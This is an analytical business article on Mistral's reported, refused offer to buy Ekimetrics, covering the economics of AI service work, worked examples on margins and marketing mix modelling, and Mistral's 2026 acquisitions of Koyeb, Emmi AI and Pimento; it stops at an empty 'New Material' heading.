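# Mistral's reported attempt to buy Ekimetrics

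## Mistral's business and the service work behind it

According to a source of the newspaper Le Figaro, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, offered to buy the French AI services firm Ekimetrics in January 2026, and Ekimetrics refused. Mistral mainly makes AI models. Large companies pay Ekimetrics to design, build and install AI systems, and they are mainly buying the work of its staff. Mistral already does some of this work itself. The case for buying a firm that does more of it depends on what a company has to do between getting access to a model and using it every day.

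### Products, revenue and funding

Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023, and the company is headquartered in Paris. On 12 May 2026, Mensch testified under oath to a National Assembly committee of inquiry into France's digital dependence. According to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he said the three founders had worked for large American technology companies, saw an oligopoly forming in generative AI and set out to counter it with about fifteen people, most of them researchers.

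Mistral began with an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. This appeals to banks and ministries because they can keep sensitive data on their own premises, as TIME (2026) noted. Mistral keeps other models closed. By March 2025, businesses were paying for access to both kinds of model and for tools to build on them. Fortune (2025) counted 200 employees that month, and in May 2026 Mensch put the staff at 1,000.

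When Mistral runs the model on its own machines, it charges by the token, a fragment of text or image that the model reads or produces. Mensch gave the example of €1 per million tokens read and €3 per million produced. In early October 2026, Mistral previewed Large 4, its largest recent model, and promised to publish the trained parameters for download on 27 October. Large 4 has about 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at any one step, according to FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026). In Mistral's preliminary results, it matched Chinese open-weight models on several tasks and scored below the best American systems.

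Alongside its models, Mistral sells an assistant called Vibe, which *Mistral AI boucle le rachat d'une start-up spécialisée dans la pub* (Paquette and Rees, 2026) identifies as the former Le Chat. It also sells Studio, for building agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks), and Forge, for training custom models. It rents out computing capacity and takes on custom projects. The clients Mensch named to the committee include the shipping group CMA CGM, the carmaker Stellantis, BNP Paribas and the French state employment agency. About 30% of revenue came from France and 75% from Europe as a whole.

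Mistral's sales have grown very fast from a small base. In February 2026 Mensch told the Financial Times that annualised revenue, the previous month's sales multiplied by twelve, was above $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. That is the latest reported figure for sales already made. Mistral's forecasts use different measures. At Davos in January, the month of the reported offer, Mensch expected revenue of more than €1 billion during 2026, according to Telecomlive's *French AI firm Mistral expects $1.2 billion in 2026 revenue* (2026). In September the finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, forecast $1 billion in *annual recurring revenue* by the end of the year, as Landauro and Howcroft reported in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. This target is easier to reach,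 because $1 billion was then worth about €860 million and a company can reach that yearly rate with sales of about $83 million in December alone.

Investors have paid for most of the growth. Mistral raised €105 million in June 2023, according to its law firm, Orrick (2026), and a €600 million round in 2024 valued it at almost €6 billion, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, led a €1.7 billion round. This valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, including the new money (Caisse des Dépôts, *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI*, 2025), and that was its valuation when Mensch approached Ekimetrics.

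Eight months after the reported offer, Samsung Electronics led a further €3 billion funding round that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion, according to the company's announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Part of the rise in valuation is the new cash itself. FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier* (2026) calculates that if all €3 billion bought new shares, the existing ones gained about 54% in a year, not the 80% that the two headline valuations suggest. Even so, Mistral is a much richer buyer than it was in January. It remains tiny beside its American rivals Anthropic and OpenAI, which Landauro and Howcroft put at $965 billion and $852 billion.

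### From access to daily use

Getting a whole department to rely on a model takes much longer than the few minutes an employee needs to try it out. FrenchWeb's *Avec New Material, MISTRAL veut maîtriser le passage du modèle au produit* (2026) uses a company's legal department to show why. The model can already summarise a contract, but the lawyers still need to know where the contracts are, who may read them, which clause supports a given answer and how a colleague approves a change.

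The work starts with choosing a task that comes up often, costs enough to be worth the trouble and produces a result someone can check. The client's specialists know which tasks qualify. Mistral's "deployment strategist" works with them, and the two sides agree at the outset on how to measure success. Mistral AI's *Partnering with ambitious enterprises at the frontier* lists this role among four that the company sends to clients, along with applied AI engineers, applied AI scientists and deployment engineers.

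The applied AI engineers then write software to connect the model to the client's data systems, which the client's IT department controls. Contracts, for example, may sit in three archives and a shared drive, in different formats and under different access rules. Lacroix, now Mistral's technology chief, regards this work as the real obstacle. According to Chiang's personal blog post *Why Enterprise AI Deployment Gets Stuck*, he believes models are already good enough to be worth a great deal to companies once the connectors, data formats and permissions are right.

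Adapting the model often requires only writing careful instructions and letting it search the client's documents. Sometimes the applied AI scientists train a model further on the client's material, or use a large model to produce a smaller one that costs less to run. Engineers also have to build an application around the model, with screens and controls, because a lawyer who must copy every passage from one program into another will soon stop using it.

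During testing, the lawyers judge whether the summaries are correct and whether the cited clause supports them, while the engineers check speed, security and what happens when a document is missing. The staff then have to learn how to operate the tool and when to distrust it. Mensch told the committee that people tend to think less as the machine does more, and that about ten designers at Mistral work on keeping users alert. The client's technicians need training too, and the services Mistral sells through Amazon's cloud marketplace, listed as *Mistral AI Enterprise Suite*, include teaching the client's team to run and extend the system.

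The system needs maintenance for as long as it is in use, because laws and contract templates change and suppliers replace their models. An answer that was correct may be wrong a few months later. Mistral's deployment engineers can keep the system secure and available, or the client can take over that work.

The company that made the model does not have to carry out any of these steps. A client with a strong technical department can do most of them itself, or it can hire an AI services firm such as Ekimetrics or a systems integrator, a large contractor such as Accenture that fits other companies' technology into a client's systems. Mistral uses forward-deployed engineers, who are employed by the supplier but work inside the client's organisation to make the product work there. The American software company Palantir made the arrangement famous, and daily.dev's *How France's Mistral Built A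 $14 Billion AI Empire*, a summary of a Forbes profile, calls Mistral's engineers "Palantir-style". According to Forbes, Mensch's pitch to executives includes a promise to send people who set up and run the technology.

ZenML, a software vendor that collects accounts of AI projects, reports that even Mistral's most technically capable customers want its engineers to work with them half-time, because few people outside the AI companies know how to deploy these models efficiently. This summary is thin evidence for a general claim, but the size of Mistral's accounts makes it plausible. The company says it supports more than 125 large enterprises. A billion dollars a year spread over 125 clients would be $8 million each. The true average must be lower, since small developers also pay Mistral and Microsoft has agreed to spend billions on Mistral's European computing infrastructure, but even a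 contract half that size can cover the cost of a resident engineer.

### The strategy Mensch described to the committee

Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, described the business as having two parts. In the first, Mistral runs models on its own machines and sells the tokens they produce. In the second, it provides a platform for agents and builds applications with its clients, who are mostly large companies. Clients that use Mistral's machines pay for what they consume, while those that install the software on their own machines pay for a licence and for what Mensch called a layer of services to transform the business. By his description, service work was part of Mistral's ordinary offer four months after the reported approach to Ekimetrics.

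Mensch also told the committee at the Assemblée nationale hearing that nobody can build a business at scale by starting with low-margin products. He said a company should begin with high-margin products and add the rest once it is big enough. The low-margin services he named were database management, hosting and virtual machines, which are commodity cloud services. He was not talking about consulting, so the remark was not an argument against buying a services firm.

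Mensch estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre for hosted AI costs about $50 billion over five years, or $10 billion a year, and can bring in about $20 billion a year. That leaves a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) of roughly 50%. The estimate is for an operator at full scale, which is the business Mensch wants. He did not expect Mistral to reach one gigawatt before 2028 or 2029, so the estimate is of little use for judging its 2026 accounts.

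Mensch also testified that European companies are slow to buy but open to working in partnership with a supplier. He said American competitors cannot easily copy that way of working, which makes the resulting revenue easier to defend. He did not divide Mistral's revenue between licences, hosting and services, so his testimony does not show how much already comes from this kind of service work.

### Whether service revenue is worth having

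The usual objection to service work is that its profit margins are lower than software's. A second copy of a program costs very little to deliver, while a second installation needs another team of engineers for another few months. Gend's *Mistral AI targets €1B revenue in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, therefore told readers to watch how quickly Mistral's high-margin platform revenue outpaces its lower-margin services.

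To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose an AI model company with €100 million in revenue, mostly from software, buys a services firm with €60 million in revenue. These figures are invented and are not Mistral's or Ekimetrics's.

| | Revenue | Gross margin | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | €70m | 75% | €52.5m |
| Services | €30m | 30% | €9m |
| Company before the purchase | €100m | 61.5% | €61.5m |
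| Services firm | €60m | 30% | €18m |
| Company after the purchase | €160m | about 50% | €79.5m |

The company makes €18 million more gross profit than before, but it keeps a smaller share of each euro of revenue. That matters to investors, who have priced Mistral as a company whose future revenue will be cheap to deliver. Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* put Mistral's valuation in early 2026 at about 34 times annual revenue, compared with 25 times for OpenAI. The lower margin also matters to researchers, because gross profit helps pay for training new models, and Mensch told the committee that Mistral was spending €1 billion on research and development this year. In the example, the services firm contributes €18 million towards such costs, whereas €60 million of extra software sales would have contributed €45 million.

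The same purchase would reduce margins less at a company that mostly hosts models. If the buyer had started with €100 million in revenue and Mensch's 50% margin, its margin would have fallen 7.5 points to 42.5%, compared with a fall of almost 12 points for the software company.

Defenders of service work reply that it shouldn't be judged by its own margin, because each installation creates model use that continues after the engineers leave. A legal department that has rebuilt its contract review around a Mistral model will keep paying for the licence or the tokens. According to Sacra, Mistral came under pressure after the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap, capable open-weight models around the start of 2025, and shifted from competing as an open-model laboratory to selling private installations, tools and help with implementation.

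A supplier also learns what to build from its client work. FrenchWeb gives the example of several companies that all need to find the documents an answer is based on. Mistral can develop that function once and sell it as part of its product at a software margin, instead of rebuilding it for each client. This is the strongest reason for a model company to employ the engineers itself, since a contractor has less reason to pass on what it learns.

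In the invented example, the purchase would double its contribution to gross profit if it led to €24 million a year in new software sales, which seems within reach for a firm with €60 million in project work. Restoring the old margin of 61.5% would be far harder, since it would take €140 million in new software sales. A buyer can therefore defend the deal quite easily if it cares about total profit, but not if it has promised investors a software company's margins.

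Service work may not keep clients on Mistral's models, and that risk is greater for an open-weight supplier than for a closed one. The connectors, permissions and screens that engineers build for a client will often work with another company's model after some adjustment, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all offer models for download. Mistral itself has used a Chinese model, which O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand, in *La Machine #91*, describe as a complication for its talk of European sovereignty. A services firm that has always chosen freely among suppliers may also appeal less to clients once one of those suppliers owns it.

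## The offer to Ekimetrics, the refusal and the talks

Mensch's reported offer would have put Ekimetrics in that position. Apart from the January offer and the refusal, Le Figaro's source said only that the two companies were still discussing a closer partnership.

The price is not public, nor are the form of payment (possibly cash, Mistral shares or a mixture), Ekimetrics's reasons for refusing, or the kind of partnership under discussion. The word "offer" could mean a written bid with a price and a deadline, or a conversation in which Mensch asked whether the founders would sell. In the second case, Ekimetrics may have refused before anyone named a price.

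### How much weight one source can bear

Le Figaro, an established national daily, had quoted both Mensch and Jean-Baptiste Bouzige, the co-founder and chief executive of Ekimetrics, in an article on open AI models (Le Figaro, 2023). This suggests that the newspaper knew whom to contact at both companies, but it doesn't confirm anything about 2026.

The account still rests on one person, and its reliability depends on who that person is. Someone at Ekimetrics would know whether the firm had refused, but would also benefit if clients and recruits heard that it had turned Mistral down. Someone at Mistral would have less reason to publicise a rejection. A banker or shareholder might hope the news would attract another bidder. A source with these motives is more likely to have distorted details, such as how firm the offer was, than to have invented the approach.

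Ekimetrics did not mention Mistral in a public announcement on 2 February 2026, within weeks of the reported offer. This is weak evidence either way, since companies seldom publicise bids they have turned down. Mistral's purchase of the cloud start-up Koyeb that month is slightly more informative. Cafetech's *Les nouvelles ambitions de Mistral* describes it as Mistral's first acquisition. A company that completed its first purchase in February was very probably looking at several targets in January, so the reported offer is plausible. Confirmation would still require a second source or a statement from one of the two companies.

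The report of continuing talks could also soon be out of date. The talks were continuing as of the day the source described them, but negotiations like these can end within weeks, with or without an agreement. Later events won't change whether Mensch made an offer in January and Ekimetrics refused it.

### Ekimetrics's size and clients

Bouzige and Quentin Michard co-founded Ekimetrics in 2006. By 2020 it had offices in Paris, London, New York and Hong Kong and more than 240 data scientists. Numeum's *Ekimetrics*, a later, undated company profile, lists 400 data experts. They work project by project in teams that mix business and technical specialists.

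Ekimetrics aims to have 1,500 employees by 2028, according to *Making AI a lever for sustainable performance* (2026), an article from Mines Paris – PSL, the engineering school where Bouzige studied. The company has also described this goal as tripling its headcount, so it had about 500 employees when it set the target in mid-2025.

Ekimetrics would have been Mistral's first large purchase; Koyeb had only about fifteen employees. Mistral had 1,000 employees by May 2026, so buying Ekimetrics would have increased its workforce by roughly half at once, with staff from a company that had developed its own habits over twenty years.

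Ekimetrics's client list helps explain Mistral's interest. In June 2025 the firm claimed more than 200 clients, including Nestlé, Estée Lauder, Renault and American Express (Ekimetrics, 2025). By early 2026 half of its revenue came from outside France, whereas Mistral made three-quarters of its sales in Europe. Buying Ekimetrics would have given Mistral access to large American companies that it might otherwise have taken years to reach.

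The figures for Ekimetrics's geographical reach are less useful. The company reported clients in 100 countries in June 2025, and Mines Paris – PSL reported 50 eight months later. The gap probably reflects different ways of counting rather than a real decline, since a single project for a company like Nestlé can cover dozens of national markets.

The projects include forecasting sales, planning maintenance and preparing the sustainability reports that EU law requires of large companies. According to Numeum, Ekimetrics had carried out more than a thousand projects, which had earned its clients over €1 billion. The earnings figure is Ekimetrics' own estimate, and the firm has an interest in measuring its results favourably.

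### Marketing mix modelling

Ekimetrics has measured the results of marketing since its early years. Its main method is marketing mix modelling, which estimates how much each kind of advertising adds to sales. An advertiser knows its total sales and what it spent on television, posters and online adverts, but not which sales it would have made without the advertising.

The modeller starts by collecting weekly figures, usually for two or three years, on sales, spending in each medium, prices, promotions and outside influences such as holidays and the weather. A regression, a statistical method, then finds the weight for each factor that best reproduces the sales the company actually made. In its simplest form the model is a sum:

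Sales = baseline + (a × television spending) + (b × online spending) + (c, in weeks with a promotion)

The baseline is what the company would sell without advertising or promotions, and a and b are the extra sales that each euro of advertising brings in. Take a biscuit maker with four weeks of invented figures:

| Week | Television | Online adverts | Price promotion | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
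| 1 | €0 | €0 | No | €500,000 |
| 2 | €40,000 | €0 | No | €580,000 |
| 3 | €40,000 | €20,000 | No | €640,000 |
| 4 | €40,000 | €20,000 | Yes | €740,000 |

Comparing each week with the one before, television added €80,000 of sales for €40,000, or €2 for every €1 spent. Online adverts added €60,000 for €20,000, or €3 per €1, and the promotion accounts for the remaining €100,000. Comparing only the first and last weeks would credit all €240,000 of extra sales to the €60,000 of advertising, or €4 per €1.

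Only part of the extra sales is profit, because the biscuits cost money to make. If the company keeps 40 cents of each euro of sales, a euro spent on television brings back 80 cents, while a euro spent online brings back €1.20. The advice would be to cut television and spend more online.

That advice assumes that an advert works only in the week it runs. But half of television's effect might carry over into the next week, half of that into the week after, and so on. In that case, €40,000 of the sales in week 3 came from week 2's television adverts, which leaves €20,000 for the online adverts, or €1 of sales per €1 spent. Television's full effect is €80,000 plus €40,000 plus €20,000 and so on, which adds up to €160,000, or €4 per €1 spent. A euro of television now brings back €1.60 and a euro online 40 cents, so the same four weeks of sales support the opposite advice.

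Four weeks of data cannot show which assumption is right. Several years of data help, because campaigns start and stop many times. It also helps if the client switches off television adverts in one region as an experiment and compares its sales with the rest of the country. The modeller must also allow for diminishing returns, since the tenth advert a viewer sees has less effect than the first, and for seasons. A toy company, for example, advertises most before Christmas, when its sales would have risen anyway.

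Much of the value therefore comes from the judgement of people who know the client's trade. The client has to come back for new estimates as prices and viewing habits change, which provides steady service work. The modeller also sees the client's prices, sales and budgets in detail, information few companies would share with a firm they don't know.

Mistral's products are less relevant to marketing mix modelling than to summarising contracts for a legal department, because the modelling works on columns of numbers and needs no language model. A language model could help gather the data or explain the results to a marketing director, but the estimate comes from the statistics. The share of Ekimetrics's revenue from work suited to Mistral's models is not public. If that share is small, Mensch was mainly trying to buy client relationships and experienced staff, and would have had to create demand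 for Mistral's models afterwards.

Ekimetrics also builds generative AI systems. In its June 2025 announcement, it claimed that 95% of these projects went from a first working version to deployment at scale, and it put the long-term success rate of AI projects across the market at 20%. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because a system can reach full deployment and still fail a year later. Ekimetrics also didn't say how many projects its figure covered. Even a much lower rate would interest Mistral, whose own engineers also work on getting AI systems from a first version to full deployment.

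### Who controls the company

Ekimetrics funded its own growth of about 30% a year for its first fourteen years. In 2020 it raised €24 million from Tikehau Capital, a French investment firm, and Bpifrance, the state investment bank. Both took minority stakes, and the founders kept a controlling one. The founders planned to spend the money on the company's data science platform, a larger library of ready-made modules, and subsidiaries abroad, including those in the United States and China.

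Ekimetrics is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a French legal form whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so a bidder cannot gain control by buying shares on the market. If the founders still held a majority in January 2026, Mensch needed their consent.

The founders may no longer own most of Ekimetrics. The latest firm evidence of who owns the company is the 2020 announcement, and investment funds like Tikehau's commonly sell their stakes after about five to seven years, which in this case means between 2025 and 2027. Bouzige was still running Ekimetrics in February 2026, but a founder can run a company without owning most of it.

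The 2020 investment was old enough that the funds behind it may have had a reason to sell. A fund that needs to return money to its own investors often welcomes a bid, and Mistral was well financed. If Tikehau and Bpifrance were still shareholders in January, either the founders overruled any wish to sell or the funds also found the offer unattractive.

### The Elevate plan

On 3 June 2025, seven months before the reported offer, Ekimetrics announced its "Elevate" plan, which aims to triple both revenue and headcount by 2028 and to make the company the world leader in deploying AI at scale. It planned to reach these goals by expanding in North America, working with universities abroad and buying other companies. Ekimetrics did not state the revenue target in euros.

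Ekimetrics changed its management accordingly. It set up four committees, including a Hypergrowth Committee that deals with acquisitions and profitability, and appointed a chief revenue officer and a chief operating officer. Ekimetrics announced separately that Eric Labaye, a former senior partner at the consultancy McKinsey and former president of the École polytechnique, had become chairman of its supervisory board.

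To triple its headcount in the three and a half years to the end of 2028, Ekimetrics would have to grow by about 37% a year. It went from 240 data scientists in 2020 to about 500 employees in 2025, which is roughly 16% a year, or less if it also had staff in 2020 who weren't data scientists. At that rate it would have about 840 people at the end of 2028, and the other 660 would have to come from faster hiring and acquisitions.

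Ekimetrics keeps partly built applications for particular industries and tasks, which its staff can adapt to a client within a few weeks. It calls itself neither a consultancy nor a subscription software company. It regards subscription software as a declining business and consulting as expensive and hard to expand, because each new project needs more consultants. In 2020, before Elevate, Ekimetrics was already positioning itself between firms that build everything to order and large platforms that clients struggle to adapt.

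If this works, Ekimetrics needs less labour for each project than an ordinary AI services firm and should earn a better margin, which would weaken the main financial objection to buying it. But Ekimetrics plans to triple both revenue and headcount between 2025 and 2028, so revenue per employee would stay the same, as it does when a consultancy grows. If software were taking over more of the work, revenue should grow faster than headcount.

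### The purchase of Actable

On 2 February 2026, Ekimetrics announced its own first acquisition, of Actable, an American firm that analyses customer data (Ekimetrics, 2026). Marketing mix modelling estimates totals, such as how many extra biscuits a television campaign sells, whereas Actable's models predict how likely each customer is to buy, how likely they are to leave, and how much they will spend over the years. A client with both could decide how much to spend on online adverts and then which customers to aim them at.

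Ekimetrics plans to gradually build Actable's technology into its own platform, while Actable continues its existing business and keeps its connections to other technology suppliers. Bouzige described the combined offer as a "platform & service" model, in keeping with Elevate.

The price is not public. The law firm BCLP (2026) advised Ekimetrics on financing the purchase but named neither a lender nor a sum. Ekimetrics probably borrowed or raised at least part of the money, since a company paying with its own cash would hardly need legal advice on financing.

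Buying a company in another country usually takes months, so Ekimetrics was probably close to completing its purchase of Actable when Mensch made his offer. The purchase is very unlikely to have been a response to Mistral. It shows that the founders were carrying out their Elevate plan at the time and spending money on it.

### Possible reasons for the refusal

Any explanation of the refusal is inference, but the simplest is that the founders wanted to stay independent. They had kept control when they took outside money, they were seven months into a plan to become a world leader, and they were about to buy a company themselves. Accepting would have turned Ekimetrics into the services arm of a younger company with a different main business.

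Bouzige's earlier remarks fit this explanation, though not perfectly. In the 2023 Le Figaro article, Bouzige called building world leaders Europe's "Achilles heel". An executive who believes that might refuse to sell a company that could become a world leader, but might also conclude that two French companies would have a better chance together, and Mistral was the obvious partner.

A growth plan also doesn't prove that founders want to keep their company. Owners publish ambitious plans before a sale too, because buyers pay for expected growth. Elevate is therefore just as consistent with a disagreement over price. If Mensch had offered a fair multiple of Ekimetrics's current revenue, and revenue tripled while the multiple held, the company would be worth three times the offer in 2028. Founders who gave the plan a 50% chance of success, and expected no growth if it failed, would value the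 company at twice the offer, before discounting for the wait and the risk. A buyer who doubted the plan would see no reason to pay that much.

The form of payment could also have been an obstacle. If Mensch offered shares, the founders would have given up control of their own company for a small stake in an unlisted one, at a valuation of €11.7 billion that they might have thought too high. Those shares later rose sharply, but nobody could have counted on that in January, and holders of unlisted shares can't realise a gain until they find a buyer.

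Ekimetrics also had reason to be cautious because its clients might doubt its advice on which model to use if Mistral owned it. The risk is greater because half of Ekimetrics's revenue comes from abroad. Mistral's European independence is a strong selling point with a French ministry but probably matters little to American Express. Ekimetrics took care to preserve Actable's links with other suppliers, which suggests that it takes neutrality between suppliers seriously.

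Marketing clients have a similar concern, since they pay for an impartial view of which adverts work. Mistral has since bought Pimento, a Paris start-up that generates adverts with AI. This was its third acquisition of the year, according to *Mistral investit des millions pour racheter...une boite de pub* (Belfiore, 2026). If the January offer had succeeded, one company would now both make adverts and judge their results. The Pimento purchase came too late to explain the refusal, but it shows the sort of conflict of interest that Ekimetrics avoided by staying separate.

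The continuing talks are weak evidence that Ekimetrics refused because it wanted to stay independent, not because the price was too low. Founders who like Mistral's technology but want to keep their company have good reason to propose a partnership, whereas two sides that disagree only on price would more likely keep bargaining. But a partnership is also a polite way to keep a sale possible after a failed bid. A second, higher offer would be a better test, and Mistral has had the money for one since September. If Ekimetrics refused again, price would be a much less likely explanation.

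## The companies Mistral did buy in 2026

Mistral bought five companies in the ten months after its reported offer to Ekimetrics. Three of them together brought it just over 50 people, about a tenth of Ekimetrics's workforce, and the headcounts of the other two are not public. Four of the five had a product or a technical speciality. Only New Material, a design studio that Mistral bought in October, does similar work to Ekimetrics.

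### Koyeb

On 17 February 2026 Mistral announced that it had agreed to buy Koyeb, a cloud computing company in Boulogne-Billancourt, just outside Paris. Landauro reported in *France's AI company Mistral buys cloud service startup Koyeb* that Koyeb's 13 employees and three co-founders were to join Mistral.

Koyeb sells "serverless" computing, which lets customers use servers without managing them. A developer ordinarily has to rent machines, install an application on them and guess how many it will need. With a serverless service, the developer hands over the code, and the provider starts machines when requests arrive, adds more when traffic rises and switches them off when it falls. The customer generally pays only for the time used.

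Idle machines are a serious expense in AI because the chips that run large models are expensive. Suppose a legal department uses its contract tool from eight to six on weekdays, or 50 of the 168 hours in a week. A machine reserved for that department would stand idle 70% of the time. If Mistral can give the machine to other clients in the remaining hours, it can serve more clients with the same hardware. The saving is limited because Mistral sells mostly in Europe, where clients want the machines at the same time of day. Loading a large model also takes a while, so some machines have to stay on for the first user of the morning.

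Mistral called the purchase a step towards a "full-stack AI champion", meaning a company that supplies everything from the data centre to the application. The week before, it had announced a €1.2 billion investment in Swedish data centres, and it needed software to run clients' applications there. Kitson (2026) reports in *Mistral makes third acquisition of 2026* that by the summer Mistral had also decided to host other developers' models. That makes such software even more useful.

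Neither company gave a price. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI In +€300M Bid* later estimated Koyeb's valuation at €24.3 million, or about €1.5 million for each person who joined. French Tech Journal's *Breaking Down Mistral AI's Bargain Acquihire Of Koyeb* calls the deal an acquihire, a purchase made mainly to hire a company's staff.

An acquihire can make sense even when the buyer could try to recruit the same people directly. Sixteen people who have built a cloud service together can start work as a team straight away. If the buyer recruited them instead, it would have to persuade them one at a time and would gain no right to the code they had written at Koyeb. A sale also gives the investors some of their money back, so they have less reason to resist it. Koyeb was only partly an acquihire, because Mistral was building a cloud business and could use the platform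 as well as the people.

### Emmi AI

On 19 May 2026, Mistral announced its purchase of Emmi AI, an Austrian company that makes AI models that predict how physical objects and processes behave. Mistral has not published the price. French Tech Journal's sources put it close to €300 million in cash and shares, while Kitson estimates €330 million. Even the lower estimate is about twelve times Koyeb's estimated valuation. Emmi AI had raised €15 million in its first large funding round only thirteen months before the announcement.

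Emmi's models speed up engineering simulations. To simulate air flowing around a car, an engineer divides the space around the car into millions of small cells. A program uses the laws of physics to calculate how the pressure and speed in each cell affect the neighbouring cells, and repeats this for thousands of tiny time steps. One run can take days. The alternative is to train an AI model on finished simulations until it can predict the result directly from the car's shape and the air's speed.

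If a carmaker wants to compare 300 shapes for a wing mirror and each conventional simulation takes a day, simulating them all would take 300 days. The engineers could instead simulate 60, train a model on the results and use it to predict the other 240 in minutes. They would then run conventional simulations of the ten most promising shapes, bringing the total to about 70 days plus the training. This final check would catch a bad shape that the model rated too highly, but not a good shape that it wrongly rejected. That second mistake is more likely when a shape looks unlike any of the first 60.

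Mistral plans to divide the work in the same way. According to Techzine's *Mistral expands from AI models to industry and infrastructure*, the AI models would make fast predictions, and engineers would use conventional simulations mainly for verification.

Mistral said it wanted to become the preferred partner of manufacturers in fields such as aerospace, cars and semiconductors. More than 30 researchers and engineers were to join its Science and Applied AI teams, according to Mistral AI's *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (2026). The Applied AI team is relevant to Ekimetrics because Mistral sends applied AI engineers and scientists to work with clients. Some of Emmi's specialists may therefore do service work, though in a narrow field where few consultants could replace them.

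DORDA, the law firm that advised Emmi and its founders on the deal, said that Linz, Austria, would become an official Mistral location alongside cities such as Paris, London and San Francisco. Emmi's staff also worked in Germany and Lithuania, and Mistral planned to hire more people locally, according to *Mistral AI acquires Latvian co-founded physics AI platform Emmi AI*, a press release on the website of Latvia's investment agency, LIAA.

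The €300 million price works out to almost €10 million for each person who joined. That is hard to explain as a hiring cost, even for rare specialists. Mistral was probably also paying for Emmi's existing models and a quicker way into selling to manufacturers.

Nine days after announcing the deal, Mistral presented products for industrial engineers, with Airbus, BMW and ASML as partners, in Mistral AI's *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026). That is far too little time to build them, so much of the work must have begun before the purchase. Techzine attributes the technology only partly to Emmi. Of the three companies testing it, ASML is the weakest evidence of demand for Emmi's models. It is a large Mistral shareholder, and its tests focus on helping service technicians and on software development, which have little to do with simulating physics.

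TahawulTech quotes Emmi's chief scientist, Johannes Brandstetter, as welcoming Mistral's science team, computing power and business customers. Emmi, a year-old company that trains large models, needed all three. Ekimetrics needed them less, because it already had large clients and marketing mix modelling uses a small fraction of the computing power that Emmi's research requires. Mistral would have had to offer Ekimetrics's founders something else, most obviously money or a larger role.

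### Pimento

Pimento's software helps marketing departments make adverts. Florent Facq and Tomás Yany founded the company in October 2022. Facq had been a manager at the Pass Culture, a French state scheme that gives young people money for cultural activities, and Yany had been an AI researcher at Apple. The software began as a tool for moodboards, the collages of images designers use to agree on a style. Marketing teams can now turn a vague idea into a slogan or an image by answering questions from Pimento's AI, Pix, which can also make the result into a short animation for Instagram.

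Paquette and Rees broke the news that Mistral had bought Pimento on 21 September 2026, and Mistral confirmed it the same day. Pimento's website lists more than 180 brands as customers, which Dina (2026) calls significant in *Mistral buys Paris adtech startup Pimento in its third acquisition of 2026*. But Paquette and Rees report that the company had operating income of only €730,000 in 2025 and lost almost €650,000. If all 180 brands had paid that year, they would have paid an average of about €4,000 each, which is typical for a software subscription but far too little for a consulting project.

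A person close to the deal told Paquette and Rees that Mistral cared more about the team's skills than about its clients. Pimento's staff were to join Mistral's engineering and product teams and work on its assistant, Vibe. Facq said they would focus on making Vibe easier to use. This makes Pimento a clearer acquihire than Koyeb and leaves the future of the advertising product uncertain.

Kitson instead interprets the purchase as Mistral's entry into online marketing campaigns. But Mistral plans to move the people who built the advertising software to a general assistant, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to sell such software. Their experience is useful there because many users of an assistant also begin with a vague request and need help working out what they want.

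Reports of the price differ too. Mistral said only "several million euros". Paquette and Rees put it at about €3.8 million, while the technology publication Sifted, working from documents, reported €12.7 million in cash and shares. Dina notes that the lower figure may or may not include the shares. It probably doesn't, because Kitson, citing a site called Konsulteer, puts the cash part at €3.6 million. The cash paid for 48% of Pimento, and Mistral exchanged 244,786 new shares of its own for the rest. Konsulteer also gives a total of €12.7 million, but it may have used the same documents as Sifted, so this may not be independent confirmation.

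### How payment in shares works

A company can buy another without spending cash by creating new shares and exchanging them for the sellers' shares. The buyer's existing shareholders then own a slightly smaller fraction of a company that includes the new business. They gain if the purchase is worth more than the fraction they gave up.

The reported terms imply a price of about €37 per Mistral share. Of the €12.7 million total, €3.6 million was in cash, which leaves €9.1 million for 244,786 shares. Mistral is unlisted, so there is no stock exchange price to compare. If the price matches that of the September funding round, which valued Mistral at about €21 billion, the company has roughly 565 million shares and Pimento's sellers would own about 0.04% of it. The official record of Mistral's share capital would show whether that count is right.

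The cash and the shares imply very different values for Pimento:

| Form of payment | Part of Pimento bought | Amount paid | Implied value of all of Pimento |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 48% | €3.6m | €7.5m |
| New Mistral shares | 52% | €9.1m | €17.5m |
| Both | 100% | €12.7m | €12.7m |

The €12.7 million total for Pimento combines payments at two different prices. Its owners received €75,000 in cash or about €175,000 in Mistral shares for each 1% of the company. The published accounts contain no explanation of the difference and no information about who received which form of payment.

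The two forms of payment also carry different risks. A seller who took cash for 1% of Pimento has a certain €75,000, while one who took shares has about 4,700 Mistral shares and will do better if they sell for more than about €16 each. Mistral's share price would have to fall by 57% to reach that level, but the holder may have to wait years to sell.

Shares can also help a buyer keep the staff, because contracts often require founders to stay for several years before they fully own them. This matters most in an acquihire, where the buyer would lose most of what it paid for if the team left soon after the deal. It is not known whether Pimento's founders accepted such a condition.

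Mistral now needs fewer shares to buy a company at a given price than it did when it approached Ekimetrics. If its existing shares gained 54% between the funding rounds of September 2025 and September 2026, as FW.MEDIA calculated, a share worth €37 in September 2026 was worth about €24 in January, when the September 2025 valuation still applied. Buying a services firm for a hypothetical €150 million, paid entirely in shares, would have required about 6.2 million shares in January, compared with about 4 million at €37.

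The sellers in this example would have gained from the rise, because their 6.2 million shares would now be worth about €230 million. Ekimetrics's owners missed a paper profit of this kind if the January offer was in shares, but not if it was in cash.

### New Material

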